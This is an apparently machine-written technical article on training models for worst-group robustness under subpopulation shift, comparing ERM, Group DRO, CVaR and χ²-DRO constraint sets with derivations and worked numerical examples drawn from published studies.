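# Subpopulation shift in supervised learning: training for the worst group when the groups are unknown, known or partly known

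## Subpopulation shift and what may be known about the groups

Subpopulation shift is a change in how common different groups are between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which people later use it. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may treat more elderly patients than the hospitals whose records trained it. The shift does harm when the model is accurate on average but inaccurate on a group that has become more common. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) measured such a gap in accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair labelled 95.0% of the test images correctly, averaged over ten runs. On the worst of sixteen groups, defined by combining hair colour with features such as sex and age, its accuracy was 53.9%, close to the 50% expected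 from random guessing.

The average can stay high because some groups are tiny. Blond men, the smallest of the sixteen groups, account for 1,387 of the training images, or 0.85%. In data with those proportions, a model that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples, so mistakes on such a small group barely change that average.

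### Average risk and worst-group risk

Write an example as $z=(x,y)$, an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, and let $\ell(\theta;z)$ be the loss, the penalty that a model with parameters $\theta$ incurs on that example. A group $D_k$ is a subset of the possible examples, and $P_k$ is the distribution of the data inside it. Zhai and colleagues define the risk of a group as the expected loss inside it, and the worst-group risk as the largest of these:

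$$R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_k}[\ell(\theta;z)],\qquad R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_{k} R_k(\theta).$$

Average risk, $R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta;z)]$, is the expected loss over the whole distribution $P$. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, each risk is an error rate, so average accuracy is $1-R$ and worst-group accuracy is $1-R_{\max}$.

Suppose that two groups, A and B, make up all the data without overlapping, and that B has a share $q$. Then

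$$R=(1-q)R_A+qR_B=R_A+q\,(R_B-R_A).$$

A model that errs on 2% of group A and 40% of group B has an average error of 3.9% when B makes up 5% of the data, which most developers would be happy with. The same model's average error is 21% if B grows to half of the data and 36.2% if it grows to 90%. The average error rises linearly with B's share, reaching 40% when every case comes from B.

The same holds for any number of groups. The mixture weights $q_k$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so $\sum_k q_k R_k\le R_{\max}$ for any weights. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reaches this result through linear programming. Average risk is linear in the weights, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of mixtures, where one group has all the weight. A developer who cannot predict the future mixture can therefore minimize $R_{\max}$ to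 bound the average risk under every mixture.

The ceiling depends on the distribution within each group staying fixed while the proportions of the groups change. This assumption is part of the usual definition of subpopulation shift, including the one in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026). If the elderly patients at the new hospital are also sicker than those in the training records, $R_k$ itself changes, and the old $R_{\max}$ is no longer a guaranteed ceiling.

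Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the assumption holds exactly. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts the label of a table row by weighting labelled rows supplied with it. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, while each group made up 25% of the test data. Accuracy was about 66% averaged over the four groups and about 31% on the worst group. TabPFN's weights on the labelled rows suggest why. The median weight on rows from the test row's own group was 97% for majority rows and 23% for minority rows, so predictions for minority rows typically relied mostly on other groups.

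### Groups that are missing from the training data

A model may also be tested on groups absent from its training data. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat this as a separate problem, called domain generalization ("domain" is another word for group in much of this literature). Their example is tumour detection at a hospital that contributed no training slides. Under subpopulation shift, in their usage, every test group occurs in training and only the proportions differ. For a satellite-image task, they report 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, with both regions present in the training data.

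The boundary is not always clear. In that same satellite dataset, the test images cover the same regions as the training images but come from later years. Koh and colleagues also mention the group that appears only very rarely in training, which could reasonably go under either heading.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "subpopulation shift". Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use it for the case in which the test groups are absent from training. A typical task would train a model to recognise dogs from poodles and terriers, then test it on Dalmatians. Standard models lost more than 30% in accuracy on most of these tasks, while human annotators lost little. The paper mentions the milder case, in which only the groups' frequencies change, in a footnote. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the term for both cases and call the unseen case "attribute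 generalization".

A reader comparing results has to check which meaning a paper uses, because the remedies differ. Methods for the narrower problem mostly change how much each training example counts. This can give 1,387 blond men as much weight as 70,000 other people, but it cannot supply examples of Dalmatians when the only dogs in the training data are poodles and terriers.

### Overlapping and disjoint groups

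Two attributes can define two different sets of groups. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with race, recorded as White or Others, and sex, recorded as Male or Female. Using each attribute separately gives four overlapping groups: White, Others, Male and Female. A white woman belongs to both White and Female. Combining the attributes gives four disjoint groups: white men, white women, other men and other women.

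A model's worst-group error depends on whether the groups are disjoint or overlapping. If the four disjoint groups are equally large and a model errs on 10% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of other men and 10% of other women, then each of the four overlapping groups (white people, other people, men and women) has an error rate of 20%. The model appears equally accurate on all of them, although its worst error on the disjoint groups is 30%. The worst error on the overlapping groups can never exceed the worst error on the disjoint ones, because each overlapping group is a mixture of disjoint groups and its error rate is a weighted average of theirs.

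Zhai and colleagues use race and sex as overlapping groups on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (Gupta, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two attributes on the same dataset but crosses them into disjoint groups, so the worst-group numbers in the two papers measure different things.

Disjoint groups are the stricter standard, but their number grows quickly with the number of attributes. Six two-valued attributes give 12 overlapping groups and 64 disjoint ones, and many of the 64 may have too few examples to learn from or even to test on.

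Groups may also fail to cover the data. For CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Zhai and colleagues use sixteen groups, each pairing one of eight identities that a comment can mention with one of the two labels. The group sizes add up to 148,304, but the training set has 269,038 comments, so at least about 45% of the comments belong to no group, and worst-group risk does not limit the errors on them.

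### Three settings for training

Gupta and colleagues compare three degrees of knowledge about the groups.

In the *domain-oblivious* setting, the training algorithm is given neither the definitions of the groups nor any record of which examples belong to them. Zhai and colleagues work in this setting and withhold even the number of groups. In the *domain-aware* setting, the algorithm is given every definition and a label for each training example that records its group or groups. In the *partially domain-aware* setting, the algorithm is given only some of the definitions during training, but the evaluation covers all the groups. On COMPAS, Gupta and colleagues let the partially aware algorithm separate people by race only, then test it on all four combinations of race and sex. For each setting, they change the constraint set, which is the collection of data reweightings that the model must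 be robust to.

They run the same comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each class counts as a group, and the partially aware algorithm is given only 20 bundles of five classes. This lack of group information is somewhat artificial, because the class is what the model learns to predict. The information is therefore in the training data, but the oblivious algorithm does not use it to form groups. Leaving sex out of COMPAS is closer to what happens in practice.

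*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that the problem is unsolvable in theory if group labels are available neither for training nor for validation, because for any imperfect classifier, one can define a group that consists entirely of its mistakes, which makes worst-group accuracy zero. Such a group need not be unrealistically small. A classifier with 95.0% accuracy makes about 8,100 mistakes on 162,770 images, almost six times the number of blond men in CelebA. A domain-oblivious method therefore has to assume something about the groups, usually a minimum size.

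### What to establish before training

The setting that applies depends on which attributes define the groups and which of those attributes the dataset records, for how many examples, how reliably, and at which stage of the work.

The attributes that define the groups depend on the task and can't be determined from the data alone. Sagawa and colleagues start with a suspected shortcut, an attribute that correlates with the label in training but may not elsewhere, and define a group for each combination of attribute and label. They made their Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. The group of concern is waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images. This approach misses groups defined by shortcuts that nobody suspects. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) worked without group definitions in *Fairness Without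 Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, partly because it is difficult to name protected features that capture the demographic groups that matter.

Even when the attributes are agreed, the data can be divided into groups in different ways. In one experiment, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reduces CivilComments to four groups, based only on whether a comment mentions any of the listed identities and whether it is toxic. A model could do well on all four and still fail on comments that mention Muslims, for example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists imperfect partitions of this sort, and multiple simultaneous shortcuts, among the failure modes that researchers have begun to study.

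Groups can be "partly known" in two ways, depending on what the data record and for how many examples. In the first, an attribute is missing for every example, as when the data record everyone's race but not their sex. This is the partially domain-aware setting of Gupta and colleagues. In the second, the groups are fully defined, but many examples lack a group label. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) study this situation in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. They note that people may decline to state their race or gender, and that in medical imaging, labelling disease subtypes, such as solid and subsolid lung tumours, takes a lot of additional work. *BARACK* (2022), which also deals with missing labels, adds that group labels often cost more than class labels because they draw finer distinctions.

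| Situation | Group definitions in training | Group labels in training | COMPAS as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-oblivious | None | None | Neither race nor sex |
| Domain-aware | All | Every example | Race and sex for everyone |
| Missing attribute | Some | Every example, for the known attribute only | Race for everyone, sex for nobody |
| Missing labels | All | Some examples | Race and sex for one person in ten |

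The two partial cases need different methods. When some group labels are missing, the labelled examples still show what each group looks like. They also give an estimate of each group's size if the labels are missing at random, but the estimate will be off if, for example, women withhold their sex more often than men do. When an attribute is hidden, no examples are labelled with it. A project can have both problems, for example when race is recorded for a tenth of the people and sex for none.

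The reliability of group labels matters most for the rarest groups. Suppose that 1,000 examples out of 100,000 belong to a minority group, and that a labelling procedure recognises all of them but also wrongly assigns 2% of the majority to the group. The labels are 98% correct overall, but about two thirds of the 2,980 examples labelled as minority actually belong to the majority. A method that concentrates on this group will therefore focus mostly on the wrong examples. This is a practical risk because people often infer group labels instead of collecting them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a technique that finds groups by clustering explanations of a model's predictions. The accuracy of the resulting labels varied considerably between datasets, and large differences in group size made SpRAy more likely to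 pick up a chance pattern.

The number of group labels a method needs depends on how it uses them. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that existing methods often need many high-quality group labels before they improve noticeably. Their method uses the examples with group labels as a target set, and reweights the examples without group labels to improve performance on that set.

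Settings also differ in the stage at which group labels are available. Training fits the model, validation chooses among versions of it, and testing measures the one chosen. Sagawa and colleagues assume group labels in training but do not give the model these labels at test time, so it cannot apply a separate rule to each group. The evaluator still needs them to calculate worst-group accuracy. *ProME* (2026) follows a common arrangement in which group labels are available for validation and testing but not for training. *D3M* calls this arrangement "partial-information". The term is easily mistaken for partial domain-awareness, but it refers to the stage at which labels are available, not which groups they describe.

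Group labels in the validation set can make a large difference even when training uses none. Zhai and colleagues obtained the 53.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA by using these labels to pick the version of the model that did best on its worst group. When they instead picked the version with the highest average accuracy, average test accuracy rose slightly, from 95.0% to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 45.8%.

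## Turning what is known into a constraint set

A developer's knowledge of the groups enters training through the constraint set. Gupta and colleagues treat training as a game between a learner, who picks a model, and an imagined adversary, who picks weights from the constraint set to maximize the model's average loss. A developer who knows the groups can restrict the adversary to weightings that make whole groups more common or rarer. If the developer knows only that a group might make up as little as 5% of the data, the constraint set must be much larger because it has to allow for every group of that size.

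### The learner and the adversary

Suppose that there are $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and that the adversary gives example $i$ the weight $w_i$. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. All weightings of this kind together form the probability simplex $\Delta_n$, and the constraint set $W$ is some part of it. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the worst weighted loss is

$$R_W(\theta)=\max_{w\in W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i),$$

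and the learner looks for the model that makes it as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w\in W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

The weights stand for how common each kind of case might be when people use the model, not for the choices of a real opponent. Ordinary training gives every example the weight $1/n$, so a weight of $3/n$ treats cases like that example as three times as common as in the training data. The relative weight $r_i=n w_i$ gives this factor directly and averages one over the data.

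The adversary chooses after seeing the model, and this order can matter. Suppose there are two examples and two models, and each model misclassifies a different example. If the adversary may use any weights, he puts all the weight on the example that the chosen model gets wrong, so the error is 100% whichever model was chosen. If he had to choose first, his best option would be equal weights, and the error would be 50%. This game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that neither player would want to change.

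Gupta and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner pick a model at random for each prediction. If it picks each model with probability one half, the error in the example is 50% under any weights, and the order of moves no longer matters. They prove more generally that the order doesn't matter if the constraint set is compact and convex (a convex set includes every mixture of its members) and the models meet some mild conditions. Their training algorithms, which build ensembles of models, rely on this result.

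The game rewards a low worst loss but doesn't require the groups to have equal losses. Gupta and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't cover other definitions of fairness, such as demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group.

### Five constraint sets

In the table below, $u_k$ is the uniform weighting of group $k$, which gives each of the group's $n_k$ examples weight $1/n_k$ and every other example weight zero.

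| Constraint set | Weights the adversary may choose | Worst weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $w_i=1/n$ for every example | Average loss |
| Group DRO | $w=\sum_k q_k u_k$, with $q_k\ge 0$ and $\sum_k q_k=1$ | Average loss on the worst known group |
| CVaR | $w\in\Delta_n$ with $w_i\le 1/(\alpha n)$ | Average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples |
| χ²-DRO | $w\in\Delta_n$ with $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(n w_i-1)^2\le\rho$ | An average that leans further towards high losses as $\rho$ grows |
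| Whole simplex | Any $w\in\Delta_n$ | Largest loss on a single example |

With ERM, the adversary has no choice and the game reduces to ordinary training.

In distributionally robust optimization over known groups (Group DRO), the adversary sets how common each group is, but all examples within a group keep equal weight. For instance, it can make waterbirds on land more common, but it can't pick out the blurriest photographs of them. Gupta and colleagues include only the separate group distributions $u_1,\dots,u_K$ in the constraint set, while Sagawa and colleagues include all their mixtures. Both sets give the same worst-case loss, because no mixture has a higher loss than the worst single group. The set with mixtures is convex, as the equilibrium result requires.

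Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can be used without knowing the groups, given only a minimum group share $\alpha$. It caps each example's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight, or 20 times for $\alpha=0.05$. With $n$ examples, the worst-case weighting gives this maximum to the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses, which uses up all the weight. The CVaR loss is therefore the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.

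If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is also Group DRO with every subset of $\alpha n$ examples as a group, because every weighting that the cap allows is a mixture of uniform weightings on these subsets. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, there are about $10^{85}$ such subsets, each containing 50 examples.

χ²-DRO limits the total departure from equal weights, so a few examples can become very heavy if the rest stay close to their ordinary weight. The set is often called a ball, with $\rho$ as its radius. Its worst weighted loss has an equivalent form with a single extra variable, a threshold $\eta$:

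$$R_{\chi^2,\rho}(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i}(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\right\},$$

where $\ell_i=\ell(\theta;z_i)$ and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* interprets the formula as follows. Examples with losses below the best threshold drop out of the calculation, and the square gives large losses above it extra influence. The adversary's weights rise in proportion to $\ell_i-\eta$, whereas CVaR gives all examples in the worst fraction the same weight.

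For a small radius there is an even simpler formula. Let $\mu$ be the mean loss and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The adversary's gain over the average is the mean of $(\ell_i-\mu)(r_i-1)$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. Zhai and colleagues show that, for nonnegative losses, he can reach this limit when $\rho\le\sigma^2/(2\mu^2)$, which gives

$$R_{\chi^2,\rho}(\theta)=\mu+\sqrt{2\rho\,\sigma^2}.$$

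A model with more variable losses therefore has a higher worst weighted loss, even if its average is the same.

Other measures of distance give other balls. The ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence underlies AdaBoost, an algorithm for combining weak classifiers. *Fairness Without Demographics* uses the χ² ball because it is straightforward to optimize and did better than the other balls of this type that the paper tested.

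If the constraint set is the whole simplex, the adversary can put all the weight on one example. That example may be the only member of a neglected group, but it may also be mislabeled. Gupta and colleagues include this set because some boosting algorithms use it.

In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues use χ²-DRO when the groups are unknown and Group DRO when they are known, and combine the two when only some definitions are known.

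### When a constraint set protects a group

A larger constraint set never lowers the worst-case value. The proof takes two lines. Let $W$ be contained in $W'$, and let $\theta'$ be the best model for $W'$:

$$R_W(\theta)\le R_{W'}(\theta)\ \text{ for every } \theta,\ \text{ because the adversary can still use every weighting in } W;$$
$$\min_\theta R_W(\theta)\ \le\ R_W(\theta')\ \le\ R_{W'}(\theta')=\min_\theta R_{W'}(\theta).$$

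The first line compares the two sets for a fixed model. The second compares them using the best model for each set, assuming that training solves both games exactly.

A constraint set protects a group for certain if the worst weighted loss is at least as high as the group's average training loss, $\hat R_k(\theta)$, whatever the losses on the individual examples. For a closed, convex set, this requires the set to contain the group's distribution $u_k$:

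$$u_k\in W\ \Rightarrow\ \hat R_k(\theta)=\sum_i u_{k,i}\,\ell_i\ \le\ R_W(\theta);$$
$$u_k\notin W\ \Rightarrow\ \text{for some losses } \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n,\quad \sum_i u_{k,i}\,\ell_i\ >\ \max_{w\in W}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i.$$

The second line follows from the separating hyperplane theorem, which guarantees that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. The resulting losses may be negative, but adding a large enough constant to each makes them positive and raises both sides equally.

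The worst weighted loss is a guaranteed ceiling only for groups inside the constraint set. A group outside the set may still have a loss below that ceiling, but this depends on the model and may stop being true as training changes it. Even the guarantee applies only to the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues distinguish a group's training loss from its loss on new cases, which can be much higher.

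These rules order most of the sets by inclusion. If every known group has a share of at least $\alpha$, then $1/n_k\le 1/(\alpha n)$, so every $u_k$ satisfies the CVaR cap and the Group DRO set lies inside the CVaR set. If the known groups partition the data, the Group DRO set also contains the equal weights of ERM. If some examples belong to no group, as in CivilComments, it may not contain them, and the average loss can then exceed the worst-group loss.

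### The radius that a χ² ball needs

For a group of share $\alpha$, $u_k$ multiplies the ordinary weight of the members by $1/\alpha$ and that of everyone else by zero. Its distance from equal weights is

$$\frac12\left[\alpha\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2+(1-\alpha)(0-1)^2\right]
=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\big[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\big]
=\frac12\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big).$$

A χ² ball contains the group exactly when its radius is at least this large. For $\alpha=0.05$, the required radius is 9.5.

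A ball with this radius also contains the whole CVaR set for the same $\alpha$. Under the CVaR cap, every relative weight satisfies $0\le r_i\le 1/\alpha$, so $r_i^2\le r_i/\alpha$. The relative weights average one, so their squares average at most $1/\alpha$. The distance from equal weights is half of that average minus one, which is at most $(1/\alpha-1)/2$. If every group has a share of at least $\alpha$, it follows that

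$$\max_k \hat R_k(\theta)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)\ \le\ R_{\chi^2,\,(1/\alpha-1)/2}(\theta)\ \le\ \max_i \ell_i .$$

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues prove the first two inequalities with a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2/2$, which is 180.5 for $\alpha=0.05$, or 19 times the radius needed. Their radius is larger because their proof bounds the distance as if every example had the relative weight $1/\alpha$. Only the group's own members have that weight, and they make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The larger radius is sufficient for any $\alpha$ up to one half, where the two formulas agree, and the smallest of two or more disjoint groups can't have a larger share than that.

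The larger ball protects smaller groups than intended. A radius of $\rho$ protects every group with a share of at least $1/(1+2\rho)$, so a radius of 180.5 protects groups as small as one example in 362. Someone who wants to protect groups of 50 in a dataset of 1,000 would end up protecting every group of three. On CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, protecting them requires a radius of about 58, while the formula in *DORO* gives about 6,770.

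In practice, developers often choose a much smaller ball. When Zhai and colleagues searched over values of $\alpha$ on CelebA, χ²-DRO reached its best worst-group accuracy at $\alpha=0.3$. Their formula gives a radius of 2.7 for this value, which guarantees protection only for groups that make up at least 15.5% of the data. Blond men make up a smaller share than that, so any benefit to them at this setting was not guaranteed.

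Papers also scale the χ² distance differently. *Fairness Without Demographics* leaves out the factor of one half, so its radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ describes the same ball as the radius in *DORO*. But its formula with the threshold $\eta$ uses the constant $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$, which is correct only for a distance that includes the one half. Implementing that formula gives a ball with twice the intended radius. For $\alpha=0.05$, the radius is 361 instead of 180.5 when the distance includes the one half. The ceiling on the group's loss is still valid but even looser.

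### A worked example with four cells

The counts below are made up, and the calculations are not from a published source. Two attributes, A and B, each take two values and divide 1,000 examples into four cells. A fixed model misclassifies 115 of them.

| Cell | Examples | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| A1B2 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| A2B1 | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| A2B2 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

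With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the worst weighted loss is an error rate. Its value depends on the constraint set:

| Constraint set | Worst weighted error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 11.5% |
| Group DRO, groups defined by A alone | 22.5% |
| χ²-DRO, $\rho=0.5$ | 43.4% |
| Group DRO, all four cells | 60% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | 100% |
| Whole simplex | 100% |

If only attribute A is known, the worse group is A2, with 45 mistakes in 200 examples, an error rate of 22.5%. This rate averages over two very different cells, and it is far below A2B2's 60% because A2B1 is larger. If both attributes are known, the error rate of A2B2 can be measured separately.

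For CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$, the adversary picks 50 examples. The model has made 115 mistakes, so all 50 can be mistakes, which gives an error of 100%.

The mean loss is 0.115 and its variance is $0.115\times0.885=0.1018$, so the worst weighted error under χ²-DRO with $\rho=0.5$ is $0.115+\sqrt{0.1018}=0.434$. The worst-case weighting multiplies the ordinary weight of each mistake by 3.77 and of each correct answer by 0.64.

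The χ² result is lower than the 60% error in A2B2 because a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only for groups that make up at least half of the data. The result exceeds the 22.5% error in A2, but the radius doesn't guarantee this, since A2 makes up only 20% of the data and also lies outside the ball. Guaranteeing protection for A2B2 takes a radius of 9.5, but the worst weighted error already reaches 100% at a radius of 3.85, where the ball becomes large enough to include a group consisting of only the 115 mistakes.

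These values all describe one fixed model, so they don't predict how accurate a model would be after training with each constraint set. Training would change the model in response to the adversary's weights, which would change its mistakes and every number in the table. The 100% for CVaR doesn't mean that training with CVaR produces a useless model, and the 22.5% doesn't mean that training with attribute A alone produces a good one.

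### Why unknown groups require a more pessimistic set

For the same model and the same protected group, the worst weighted error is higher when the developer doesn't know the groups. Group A2, for example, makes up 20% of the data and has an error rate of 22.5%. A developer who knows attribute A can use Group DRO, which gives a worst weighted error of exactly 22.5%. One who knows only that the smallest group makes up 20% of the data gets 57.5% with CVaR, because the worst 200 examples include all 115 mistakes. With χ²-DRO, the required radius of 2 gives 75.3%, and the radius of 8 from the formula in *DORO* gives 100%.

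Some of this pessimism is unavoidable. If any 200 examples might be the group that matters, a convex constraint set must include the uniform weighting of every such subset to guarantee protection. The CVaR set is the smallest convex set that does, because it contains only those weightings and their mixtures. χ²-DRO adds weightings that are unnecessary for the guarantee.

Error rates are an especially poor guide when the groups are unknown. For a model with average error $e$, the CVaR error is $e/\alpha$ and the χ²-DRO error is $e+\sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)}$, each capped at 100%. Neither formula depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose a second model also makes 115 mistakes, but splits them 69, 23, 17 and 6 across the four cells. Its worst cell has an error rate of 12%, compared with 60% for the first model, yet both models have the same CVaR and χ²-DRO errors for every $\alpha$ and $\rho$. Gupta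 and colleagues cite an earlier result that ERM already achieves the lowest possible CVaR or χ²-DRO loss when the loss counts mistakes and the model is a single, non-random classifier.

These methods can therefore help only if training uses a graded loss, which distinguishes a narrow mistake from a confident one. According to *Fairness Without Demographics*, the method works well when losses differ much more between groups than within them. In the ideal case, every example in a group has the same loss. If each example in the four cells had a loss equal to its cell's error rate, the worst 5% would be the 50 examples in A2B2. CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ would then be 0.60, the same as Group DRO on the four cells. χ²-DRO at a radius of 9.5 would also give 0.60, since no weighted average can exceed the largest loss.

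The opposite happens when a group with a low average loss contains a few very hard examples. *Fairness Without Demographics* describes this as the worst case for its method, because training then concentrates on a group the model already handles well. The first model in the example has this problem when the loss only counts mistakes. A1B1 has the lowest error rate and A2B2 the highest, but each contains 30 of the 115 mistakes, so an adversary that spreads its weight evenly over the mistakes gives the two cells the same weight.

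Sagawa and colleagues warn that general sets such as divergence balls can make training overly pessimistic because they include implausible distributions. Groups based on prior knowledge keep the set small, but the developer has to name the right ones. In the example, using only attribute A gives a worst weighted error of 22.5%, the least pessimistic result apart from ERM, but the error rate in A2B2 is 60%.

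## Training when the groups are unknown

Without any group labels, a developer can still assume that every group worth protecting makes up at least some fraction α of the data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* bases a training method on this assumption. The method minimizes the worst weighted loss over a χ² ball large enough to contain every such group. If that loss is small, the loss of each of these groups is small too, so the developer doesn't need to know which groups exist.

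The paper is concerned with a model that a company keeps retraining on data from its own users. People for whom the model works badly tend to stop using it. Their group then supplies less of the next training set, so the next model works even worse for them and more of them leave. The paper calls this disparity amplification and describes it with the equation

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k .$$

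Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of them who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the group's risk $R_k$ rises.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is a single number θ. Everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has 1, and the loss is the squared distance from θ. When the groups are equally large, ERM gives θ = 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If the group at 1 grows to 60% of the users, ERM gives θ = 0.2, and the loss is 0.64 for the larger group and 1.44 for the smaller one. With the retention function $e^{-R}$, 53% of the larger group stay but only 24% of the smaller one. The paper shows that the equal split is unstable under this retention function, so even a small chance imbalance grows. χ²-DRO with a ball that protects groups as small as 40%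 of the users would keep θ at 0, because moving it towards either group raises the other's loss.

The paper also proves that a group's share stays above α in the next round if the worst weighted loss is low enough, though this condition is hard to check in practice. The evidence that the method works comes from a simulation and a test with people.

The simulation has two groups of points in a plane. One line classifies both groups accurately, but the best line for either group alone classifies only 50% of the other correctly. In each round, 1,000 new users join each group, and users leave in proportion to their group's error rate. With ERM, accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With χ²-DRO, it stayed at about 80%. When the minority made up 1% of the data, χ²-DRO still classified 75% of it correctly.

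The paper's test with people used next-word predictors trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with varying shares of each dialect. Crowd workers retyped ten tweets with the help of one of these predictors and answered a survey, which gave 1,000 responses. These responses were used to simulate how the two user groups would grow or shrink. χ²-DRO raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

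This is weaker evidence than a real deployment would give. The workers represented a dialect group because of the tweets they had to type rather than how they normally write, and nobody retrained a system on the users who remained. The workers' comments also suggest that they cared more about having slang completed than common words, so part of the gain came from a mismatch between the training loss and what people wanted.

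### One training step

Like χ²-DRO, CVaR can be written with a threshold η, which makes both methods easy to add to ordinary gradient training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_\eta\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+ +\eta\right\}.$$

χ²-DRO replaces the average excess over the threshold with its root mean square, and the factor $1/\alpha$ with $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$. A training step then goes as follows:

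1. Compute the loss of every example in a batch.
2. Find the η that minimizes the expression.
3. Keep this η fixed and change the model slightly to reduce the excess losses.

Take a made-up batch of ten examples with losses 2.4, 1.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Let α be 0.2, for which the smallest sufficient χ² radius is 2. The methods give the examples the following shares of the gradient:

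| Loss | ERM | CVaR | χ²-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 10% | 50% | 64.3% |
| 1.4 | 10% | 50% | 28.6% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Each of the other seven | 10% | 0% | 0% |

For CVaR, any threshold between 0.8 and 1.4 gives the minimum of 1.9, which is the mean of the two highest losses. For χ²-DRO, the best threshold is 0.6. Three examples have losses above it, by 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and their weights in the gradient are proportional to these amounts. The worst-case weighted average loss is 2.0, compared with an ordinary average of 0.64.

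A developer can also treat η as a hyperparameter and train the model to minimize the average of $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2$ with η fixed. *Fairness Without Demographics* notes that a binary search finds the best η if the loss is convex in θ.

### Outliers also have high losses

In the example batch, χ²-DRO gives almost two thirds of the gradient to the example with a loss of 2.4. That example may belong to a neglected group, or it may have the wrong label. The training algorithm uses only the loss, so it treats both cases alike. *Fairness Without Demographics* left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and still resist outliers.

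Zhai and colleagues studied the problem on COMPAS with a small neural network. CVaR and χ²-DRO both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimizer was working properly.

To test whether outliers were responsible, they trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this on the rest until they had deleted 1,000 of the 5,049 examples in five rounds. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. They then flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset, which hardly affected ERM but made both DRO methods much worse and unstable again.

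The experiment's label flipping is more convincing than its deletion of the hardest fifth of the data. The deletion removes wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled people with unusual histories, and a method for neglected groups should protect some of them.

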